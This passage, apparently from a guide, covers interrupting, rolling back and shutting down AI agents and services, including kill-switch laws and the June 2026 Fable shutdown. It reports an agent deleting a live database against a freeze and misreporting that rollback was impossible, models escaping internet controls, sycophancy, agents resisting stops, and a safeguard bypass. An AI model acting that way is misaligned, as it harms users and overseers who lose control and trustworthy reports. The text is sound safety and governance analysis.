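| Reverse its work | 4,000 move back, still without the lost addresses | Staff cancel the midnight job but can't recall emails |

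Killing the agent is the worst choice here, but it makes sense when the agent itself is the danger, such as when an attacker has taken control of it and any further action could do harm. Staff then have to cancel the midnight job separately.

The choice between holding and finishing depends on whether the second address matters. Suppose repairing one record counts as a loss of 1 unit, and a hold counts as a loss of 30 units in delay and staff time. If there is a 40% chance that the address matters, the average loss from finishing is 0.4 × 480 = 192 units. The operator should hold whenever that chance is above 30/480, or about 6%.

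Finishing becomes a better choice as less work remains. With *n* customers left, the loss from finishing is 0.4 × 0.08 × *n* units, which is less than 30 when *n* is below about 940. If the warning had come after 9,500 customers, the agent should probably have finished, and staff could have repaired the addresses afterwards.

Reversing the work wouldn't restore the missing second addresses, because the agent has deleted the originals and the new system never stored them. It would also take another 200 minutes and erase any changes customers had made to their new records. If last night's backup still has the 320 missing addresses, staff can copy them into the new system and leave the other 3,680 records alone.

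The hold therefore comes first, and staff can decide about repairs while it lasts. As with any restart, the agent has to check both systems for changes before it resumes.

### Make steps repeatable and reversible

Most of the trouble in this example comes from the order of the steps. The agent should write the new record, compare it with the old one, mark the old one as moved, and delete it a week later. Stopping the agent between any two of these steps would then lose nothing, and the comparison would have revealed the missing addresses early. The agent should also send the notices only after a person has checked the results.

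The agent also needs checkpoints, which are saved records of how far it has got. Frequent checkpoints take time, while infrequent ones leave more work to redo after a stop. John Young's approximation from 1974 gives the interval that wastes the least time, where *c* is the time needed to save a checkpoint and *M* is the average time between stops:

*interval = √(2cM)*

If saving takes 5 seconds and a stop comes every 10 hours on average, the agent should save every 600 seconds, which is every 200 customers. The formula includes only lost time, so the agent should save more often if a half-moved record can also harm a customer.

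Even with checkpoints, staff may not know whether the last action before a stop went through. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, warns that an agent may repeat irreversible actions after a restart, for example by making the same payment twice. The usual remedy is to give every action a fixed identifier, such as "notice for customer 4,001", and have the receiving system ignore repeated requests. This makes the action idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. It also helps to save a completion record in the same operation as the change, so that neither can exist without the other. *Agent libOS* (2026) reviews this technique.

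A database can fully undo its own unfinished transaction, but it can't undo what another company's system has done. Engineers handle those outside actions with compensating transactions, which are new actions that offset earlier ones, such as a refund for a payment. In the "saga" pattern, the designer pairs each step with a compensation, and after a failure the system typically runs the compensations in reverse order.

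An agent can't undo or correct some of its actions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) classifies actions as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and lets an agent take non-compensable actions only with explicit authorisation. In the migration, the agent can delete a record it created or send a correction after a mistaken email, but it can't restore an address after deleting the only copy. The designer should classify the actions before the task starts, when there is still time to move or remove the irreversible steps.

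Engineers also need to prepare the compensations in advance. *SagaLLM* (2025) describes a system that saves the inputs, outputs and reasoning of each step and tracks which steps depend on which, so that it can reverse the steps in a suitable order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM prompts a language model to find the right compensation for each operation, and the model can get this wrong. An engineer who writes and tests the compensations beforehand avoids that risk.

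Even tested compensations will sometimes fail. If each one fails once in 1,000 attempts, reversing 4,000 records produces four failures on average and has a 98% chance of producing at least one. Other agents may also have changed the same records since. A large reversal therefore needs its own log and final check.

Few researchers have worked on this. Only 27 of the 435 works the survey covered (6%) included any way to roll back an agent's work.

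### The Replit database

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to make no changes, but it deleted a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

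The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access to delete the database. Removing its write permission would have enforced the freeze whatever the model produced. Lemkin might have given up on recoverable data if he had believed the agent. Staff should test the rollback before the task and check the backups themselves after an accident.

Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. An agent can then make mistakes in a development database without affecting customers.

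### Limits that don't need the agent's cooperation

A designer can also set limits that stop the agent if nobody is watching it. In the migration, the setting determines how many customers the agent can still move after staff lose contact with it:

| Limit | Customers moved after contact is lost |
|---|---|
| Access key that lasts 8 hours | All 6,000 that remain |
| Access key that lasts 10 minutes | Up to 200 |
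| Approval needed after every 100 customers | Up to 100 |
| Timer that stops work after three missed signals, one minute apart | About 60 |

An access key that expires during a step can leave that step half-finished, so the agent should renew the key at a checkpoint. Revoking the key also prevents the agent from undoing its work. The survey found no research that measured how well rollback works after an agent's authority has lapsed. The simplest solution is a separate recovery program that has its own credentials and that staff activate only when needed.

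Approval after the first 100 customers would have been especially useful here. The chance that none of the 100 has a second address is about 1 in 4,000 (0.92¹⁰⁰), so a person who compared the old and new records would almost certainly have found the fault 3,900 customers earlier. The designer could space later approvals further apart.

Spending limits work the same way. An agent that issues 20 refunds a minute at £50 each pays out £1,000 a minute, and a cap of £5,000 stops it after five minutes. All its sub-agents have to share one cap, because ten with separate caps could spend £50,000.

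The timer resembles the dead man's handle on a train, which applies the brakes when the driver lets go. A supervising system sends a signal every minute, and the agent's access ends when the signals stop. If 1% of signals get lost at random, a timer that reacts to a single missed signal causes a false stop about every 100 minutes. A timer that waits for three missed signals in a row causes one about every two years. False stops will be more common if one network fault can block several signals. The timer should put the agent on hold, with time to finish the records in progress.

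Like a chemical plant's safety system, these limits have to be separate from what they control. They can be built into the database, for example, or into a gateway that handles all of the agent's requests.

### Response time and the ability to roll back

Carlucci and colleagues turn the hazards they identify into requirements for the company that runs the agent. One requirement is that the company must be able to detect and stop any safety-relevant action faster than the agent can carry it out. If it can't, it must slow the agent down or hold back the agent's output until reviewers catch up.

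Based on what AI companies have published, they assume that a human reviewer sees a suspicious case about 30 minutes after the agent finishes an interaction. In 30 minutes the migration agent moves 600 customers. To keep that number below 100, the company would have to slow the agent to about three customers a minute, and the remaining 6,000 would take 30 hours instead of five. Holding back output slows the work much less, because the agent can write new records at full speed while the system delays every deletion and email until a reviewer has had time to object.

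According to Gulf News, when one of OpenAI's most severe monitoring alerts goes off, the company pauses the activity unless staff establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false, so the pause happens even if no one responds. But a fast agent can do a lot in 30 minutes, so irreversible actions should be paused before the alert is investigated.

The system must also allow a rollback or an emergency shutdown at any point in the task. If either becomes impossible, the company must restore it before the agent takes any more safety-relevant actions. The migration broke this rule with its first deletion, because from then on the company depended on a backup that nobody had tested. If the normal stop fails, Carlucci and colleagues would have staff shut down the underlying computers, isolate the network or revoke the credentials.

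They also require the system to detect when a task turns out to be beyond what the company has tested the agent for, and either halt the task or continue in a degraded mode with closer supervision. If an agent has already caused harm because it was more capable or had more freedom than the safeguards allowed for, the company must halt it and audit everything it did. The agent may not resume until the company has shown that the safeguards are adequate.

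Someone must have the authority to carry out these requirements. In AI companies' public documents, Carlucci and colleagues found a named role that can approve early internal use of a model, but none that can pause or restrict it. The companies may have assigned that authority privately.

### The NCSC's advice

On 20 August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents, pending formal guidance. It followed several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. In one, during security tests in July, OpenAI research models running with reduced safeguards got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI said customer data was unaffected.

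Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that the NCSC advises organisations to make sure they can halt an agent's activity immediately. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that this includes restricting the agent's network access and its communication with the computers that run the model. Cutting off communication with the model works because the program that carries out the agent's actions then receives no new ones. Neither measure cancels a payment that another system has already accepted.

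The rest of the advice limits how much there is to stop. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, lists four levels of network access:

1. The agent can reach the whole internet.
2. It can reach only an approved list of destinations.
3. It can reach only the service that runs its model.
4. It has no outside access, and the model runs inside the same closed environment.

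At level 1, an agent can leave work on any number of outside systems, and staff may struggle even to list them. At level 2, staff have a list of systems to check. The migration agent would need level 2, with the two billing systems and the mail service as its approved destinations.

The NCSC also wants each agent to have its own identity and short-lived credentials, so that staff can trace an action to one agent and stop only that agent. If ten agents share a key, revoking it stops all ten. The NCSC tells organisations not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model, because these can fail or an attacker can bypass them. It also warns that an agent may discover weaknesses in the controls around it. Organisations should name a person responsible for each agent's activity and make it easy for outsiders to identify whose agent it is. An outside company that receives strange requests can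 then report them to someone who can act.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from May that the NCSC helped write, covers recovery more fully. It recommends that agents stop by default and refer uncertain cases to a person, and that organisations keep earlier versions they can return to. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The guidance also recommends denying agents write access to logs, which matters for recovery because staff need an accurate record of what to reverse.

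These rules are sensible, but "halt immediately" needs a careful definition. For the migration, it should mean that the agent starts no new records and has a few seconds to finish those in progress. If the agent doesn't comply, it should be forcibly stopped.

### Interrupting an agent with a message

Sending an agent a message is often the easiest way to interrupt it. The agent can then use what it knows about the task to stop at a sensible point, but it has to interpret the message correctly.

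In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents handle changed instructions. They ran six models from 2025 on 165 web tasks, such as shopping or managing a code repository. They sent the agent a message at 60% of the length of an earlier uninterrupted run. The message added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. The environment was not reset, so the agent had to build on the work it had already done.

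When the message added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 55% of the tasks, compared with 13% when it never received the message. The weakest, Mistral Large 3, completed 23%. Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the interruption. Unsuccessful agents often produced much more text before they failed, so lengthy output after an interruption may be a warning sign of failure.

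The message also caused some failures. Opus completed 22 tasks without the message and failed one of them when it arrived. Mistral failed five of its 14. The numbers are small, and some of the difference may be chance, since an agent can fail a task on one attempt and complete it on the next.

These messages gave the agent new requirements and never told it to stop, which is a simpler request. Newer models would probably do better, too. Still, the results are a reason to check that the agent has followed a message, and to have a way to stop it that doesn't depend on its cooperation.

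Returning to the task after an interruption is a separate difficulty. *IHBench* (2026) tests whether voice agents resume at the right step after a caller interrupts them, such as during a medical booking, across ten business areas and six kinds of interruption. Proprietary models lost performance about 3.3 times more slowly than openly available ones as conversations grew longer. The ability to recover was also largely separate from the skills that another voice benchmark measures, so a buyer can't infer it from a good general score.

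### The agent's own disposition

In tests, AI agents have sometimes interfered with attempts to stop them. Researchers have therefore studied what would give an agent a reason to accept being stopped.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) set out a simple model in *The Off-Switch Game*. An agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The agent wants what is good for the person but is unsure whether its planned action, worth *U*, is good or bad. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by zero:

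*E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)*

If the person stops the agent whenever finishing would do harm and otherwise lets it finish, waiting for their decision is never worse on average than finishing at once or switching off. Suppose the migration agent estimates an 80% chance that finishing is worth 10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Finishing at once is worth 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 8, because the person stops the agent in the bad cases.

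However, if the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*, which is better than finishing only if *e* is below one third. If the agent is instead 99.9% sure that finishing is good and the person errs 10% of the time, finishing is worth 9.97 and waiting about 8.99, so the agent has a reason to ignore the switch. The result therefore depends on the agent sharing the person's aims and being suitably unsure of its own judgement, and engineers don't know how to guarantee either in a language model.

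*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies agents that learn by trial and error. In the paper's example, a robot earns rewards for sorting boxes indoors or carrying boxes in from outside. If it rains while the robot is outside, a person switches it off and brings it in. The robot loses reward each time, so it may learn to stay indoors, which the person did not intend.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines an agent as safely interruptible if it eventually learns to behave as though interruptions will never happen. The paper proves that Q-learning, a common learning method, can meet this condition because it updates its estimates using the best next action, even when an interruption forces a different one. Sarsa, a related method, learns from the action actually taken, so it needs a small modification. The proofs assume that interruptions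 leave the agent enough opportunity to explore, and they describe what it learns in the long run. They don't cover an agent that can already work out from general knowledge that being stopped would prevent it from finishing its task.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around a rule. If the company using the migration agent had forbidden it to store addresses outside the address field, the agent could not put a customer's second address in a comments box. It would have to stop and report that it could not move customers with two addresses. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and intends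 a revised version to guide development from 2027.

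## Switch off or restrict an AI service that many people use

Stopping a single agent usually affects one company, but if the provider switches off the model behind it, every other agent, chatbot and program that uses the model also stops, including those working properly. An order from the US government had this effect in June 2026, and lawmakers in Washington and California now want explicit powers to order shutdowns. Whoever gives such an order has to decide how much of the service to stop.

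### Where to cut

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a guide for policymakers in November 2026. In it, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, sort shutdown mechanisms by the layer of technology they act on. Each layer has an "intervention owner", who has the technical control to carry out an order and may not be the company that built the AI. For a typical service that runs in data centres, the options look roughly like this:

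| Level | Who usually controls it | Narrow cut | Broad cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Data-centre operator | One chip | Every chip running the model |
| Data centre | Cloud company, or a developer with its own site | One row of machines | The whole site |
| Network | Internet provider or cloud company | One address | All traffic to the service |
| Model access | Developer, and cloud platforms that resell the model | One version | Every model the developer offers |
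| Account | Developer or reselling platform | One user | Everyone with a certain pattern of use |
| Capability | Developer | One type of request | All use of outside tools |

Intervening at the physical levels is the least precise option, because a large data centre runs many unrelated services and a large AI service is usually spread across several sites. Cutting the power to one site could stop a hospital's booking system while leaving the dangerous model running elsewhere.

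Feldgoise and colleagues say officials should look for the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will halt the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking their address or account may be enough. If an agent has escaped its test environment without its developer noticing, officials may need several broader cuts, which different owners must coordinate.

A narrow measure often reduces the danger without ending it, and the rule doesn't specify how much danger may remain. Suppose a service answers 100 million legitimate requests a day, and attackers are using it to break into other companies' computers. Each unanswered legitimate request counts as a loss of 1 unit, and *X* is the harm the attackers would do in a day if nobody stopped them.

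| Measure | Share of the attack it stops | Legitimate requests lost | Total daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the known attackers' accounts | 50% | Almost none | 0.5*X* |
| Block all cybersecurity requests | 95% | 2 million | 0.05*X* + 2 million |
| Withdraw the model | 100% | 100 million | 100 million |

Blocking cybersecurity requests is the best choice when *X* is between about 4.4 million and 2 billion. Above that, the provider should withdraw the model. If users can fall back on an older model that meets 90% of their needs, the losses from both broader measures fall by 90%, and withdrawal becomes the best choice once *X* reaches about 200 million rather than 2 billion.

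### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published a week later, says that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its standard evaluations and a small trial with users had looked good.

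Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, to reduce the worst effects quickly. The next day it began to restore the previous version of the model. ChatGPT kept running throughout both changes, and the rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

OpenAI controlled both the instructions and the model, and it still had an earlier version that behaved better, so it could apply a quick partial fix while it prepared the complete one. Detecting the problem was the slow part, since two days passed between the release and the first correction.

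### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners who defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive under export-control law to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for all customers because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed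 the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

The letter cited national security but gave no specific details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic found that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including some much weaker ones. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but if its tests were sound, withdrawing Fable took very little away from an attacker.

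On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but it also flags more harmless coding requests than before. At a 99% block rate, an attacker who tried 300 times would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once, if each attempt were independent. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic also monitors for misuse, which should make 300 attempts hard to hide.

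The final remedy therefore restricted one capability, whereas the order had restricted people by nationality. An American criminal could have used the same technique, and the order also covered foreign hospitals that had done nothing wrong. Anthropic needed about two weeks to build and test the classifier, so it wasn't available on the first evening. The company might have been able to widen its existing cybersecurity filters overnight and keep the model running for everything else, though this would have caused many more false alarms.

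*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Restricting a model before many people use it is far less disruptive than withdrawing one that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

### Proposed laws in the United States

Congressman Lieu, a California Democrat, complains that in June there were no risk thresholds and no options between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he writes. On 23 July, he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to create a procedure.

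The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend individual accounts and shut the system down. Officials writing the detailed rules would also have to consider gentler steps, such as slowing the service, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version.

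The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The definition includes:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system hiding its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitor
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended
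- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage

A company that defied an order could pay up to $20 million a day. A company given an order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and no reply within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the Fable and Mythos shutdown and to the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Neither event would probably qualify under the bill. The Amazon researchers got Fable to do something its safeguards should have blocked, but the model wasn't pursuing a goal of its own. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep.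 Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The bill excludes structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. A court might decide that the test ended when the agent got out, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but Congress could settle the question by adding one sentence to the bill.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends.

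The AI Emergency Button Act has made no more progress. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports that the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a bill of that name on 16 September, and that Congressman Tom Kean Jr introduced another in the House on 24 September. Feldgoise and colleagues list Kean's bill among the proposals to require kill switches.

California has come closer to a detailed plan, though it has no shutdown power yet. Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September asked experts how to advance a kill switch, with an independent body continually verifying that it works, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The order did not require companies to install one. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and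 promptly, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

The state published the resulting recommendations on 16 November. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a power to order a model halted on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order when the danger passes. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the power is meant for cases where a company refuses to contain its system.

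These recommendations need legislation. On 1 December Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that he would issue another order the following week to speed up preparations, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). The new Legislature meets on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

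### The European stop requirement

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Designers must let human overseers intervene in a system's operation or bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but amendments have postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

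As with a reactor or a ventilator, halting an AI service isn't enough to make the situation safe. If a hospital's triage software stops, the safe state might be nurses sorting patients by hand. This requires enough nurses and a current list of patients, which a button that only ends the program would not provide.

The article concerns individual high-risk systems more than general-purpose services like ChatGPT. European authorities can order the withdrawal of a high-risk AI system in some circumstances, but according to a legal briefing on Mondaq, it is unclear how that would work when the system runs outside the EU. The briefing also describes a British MP's proposal to let the government shut down an AI system, or the data centre running it, if there are reasonable grounds to think someone has compromised it and that it is likely to disrupt critical infrastructure or harm people.

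### Why require a switch

The most obvious reason to prepare these controls in advance is speed. OpenAI needed about a day to restore an old version of GPT-4o, and a day could be far too long in a fast-moving cyberattack. A company that has already built the controls and decided who may use them can act in minutes.

The people using the switch may still have to decide before they know what is happening. Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI raises this problem in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, an interview with Hall for *Scientific American*. The June order was quick, but it cut off far more people than it named. Speed is most useful at the account and capability levels, where a mistake does little harm and officials can investigate while the restriction is in place.

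A mandate would also make someone answerable for failing to shut a service down. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that companies have weak incentives to use a switch even when it is easy to build, because a shutdown loses them customers and disrupts their operations. The reactor owner who bears only a tenth of the harm from an explosion has the same bias against shutting down. A government has its own biases, though, since officials may face more blame for an attack they failed to stop than for a million small businesses losing a tool. The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this by requiring a report to Congress after every order, explaining the reasons for it.

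In a survey cited by ITPro, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. The survey covers organisations in general, so it doesn't show that large AI developers lack such controls, but no US federal law requires those developers to prove they have them. California's plan would make developers demonstrate that they can shut a model down. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, it would also require switches that the company's own AIs can't compromise.

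Testing a live service risks causing an outage, so a developer can start with 1% of the traffic at a quiet hour and check that the backup takes over before testing a larger share.

Some designs would greatly increase the risk of accidental outages. Nitzberg suggests building data-centre chips that stop working unless they receive a keep-alive signal from the authorities every minute. A rogue AI or an unwilling company would find this hard to ignore. But if the signal is available 99.9% of the time, it is missing for nearly nine hours a year, and every chip that depends on it could stop at once. The designers would need several independent sources for the signal and a longer time limit, but the longer limit would also delay a deliberate shutdown.

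### Why not to

Many people depend on these services and have no say in a shutdown. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro that a model's sudden disappearance could disrupt business workflows. Mondaq gives the example of an accountancy practice whose agent signs up new clients and runs compliance checks. The firm might manage without it for a few days, but not for months. Its contract probably won't help. Under Anthropic's standard terms, for example, Anthropic can suspend a service that the law prohibits and isn't liable for the customer's losses.

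These customers could lose the service even without a kill-switch law, because a provider can have an outage or go bankrupt, and the June shutdown happened under an export law. Firms therefore need a tested backup, such as an older model, another provider or a manual procedure. The state should still bear some responsibility for the transition, because a small clinic can't easily keep a second AI system ready in case a regulator switches off the first.

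A harder objection is that a government could use the switch to punish a company it dislikes or to put pressure on other countries. Mondaq notes that the June letter cut off users in Britain without warning, and treats this as a threat to national security. Attackers might also seize the switch, which is an attractive target because it can stop the service for everyone.

Supporters can reply that the power already exists and that a statute would limit it. Anthropic itself believes governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process based on technical facts. But the supporters' reply only partly works for the AI Kill Switch Act, which would add a new power without removing the old one. An administration that found the Act's requirements inconvenient could go back to export controls. To prevent this, Congress would have to prohibit that use of export controls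 or at least apply the same safeguards to it.

To guard against attackers, larger restrictions on a service can require more approvals. One engineer on duty might suspend an account, while withdrawing a whole model would need two people from different organisations. Factories let any worker stop a job because stopping is usually safe there, but stopping a nationwide AI service may not be.

The remaining objection is that a switch can't reach every copy. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point points out in ITPro that AI runs on phones and laptops as well as in data centres, and someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. Vermeer calls a global shutdown "almost impossible". Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can run the model on their own machines, and the developer can't recall those copies.

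Vermeer considers a cutoff technically trivial for a model that runs only on servers the developer controls, such as Fable or ChatGPT, and he thinks local measures could be enough for the incidents so far. For a model with published weights, a shutdown can work only before publication, so officials who want any control have to examine the model before then.

### What a shutdown order must specify

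Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who may trigger a switch, what it shuts off and when that is justified. A one-page order can settle these points. The right-hand column below shows an invented order responding to a bypass technique that attackers are using against electricity companies.

| Element | AI Kill Switch Act | Example of a usable order |
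|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Two independent teams have reproduced the technique, and one attack is under way |
| Scope | Action in proportion to the incident | Block requests about grid-control software; withdraw the model if attacks continue after six hours |
| Authority | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | A named official, with a second agency's approval before any withdrawal |
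| Critical users | Officials consider infrastructure when writing the rules | 50 listed grid defenders keep access through verified accounts |
| Verification | The company confirms, then the department audits | Both teams repeat the technique, and the listed users confirm that they still have access |
| Expiry | None | 72 hours, renewable only on fresh evidence |

An order that can be issued only after an incident may come too late. California's test of an imminent catastrophe allows earlier action, but a forecast of catastrophe is easier to get wrong or abuse than a record of damage. One compromise is to allow restrictions on accounts and capabilities when there is a credible threat, and to require stronger evidence for withdrawing the service entirely.

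A restriction has to be based on distinctions the provider can make. The June order applied to foreign nationals, whom Anthropic couldn't identify, so in practice it applied to everyone. Exemptions have the same limit, so a hospital can keep its access during a shutdown only if the provider has verified its account beforehand and can keep the model running for that account alone.

Each exemption is also a way in for an attacker. If every exempt organisation has a 0.1% chance of losing control of its account during the shutdown, a list of 1,000 gives attackers a 63% chance of finding at least one way in. With 50 organisations, the chance is about 5%. The list should therefore contain only users who would suffer serious harm before they could switch to a backup, and those who need the model to fight the attack.

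Officials need to verify that the hazard has stopped as well as that the model is off. A provider can truthfully report that it has disabled a model while a reselling platform still offers it, or while the attackers have moved to another company's model. If the attack continues unchanged after the shutdown, the order probably had the wrong target, and officials should look for another.

An expiry date makes officials justify each extension. With a 72-hour limit, the government would have had to renew the June order five times to keep it in force for 18 days, and to compare Anthropic's test results with its own evidence each time. Because millions of people depend on the service, the government's order should lapse by default, unlike a latched stop on a machine. But the provider should still have to show that it has dealt with the cause before it restores full access.
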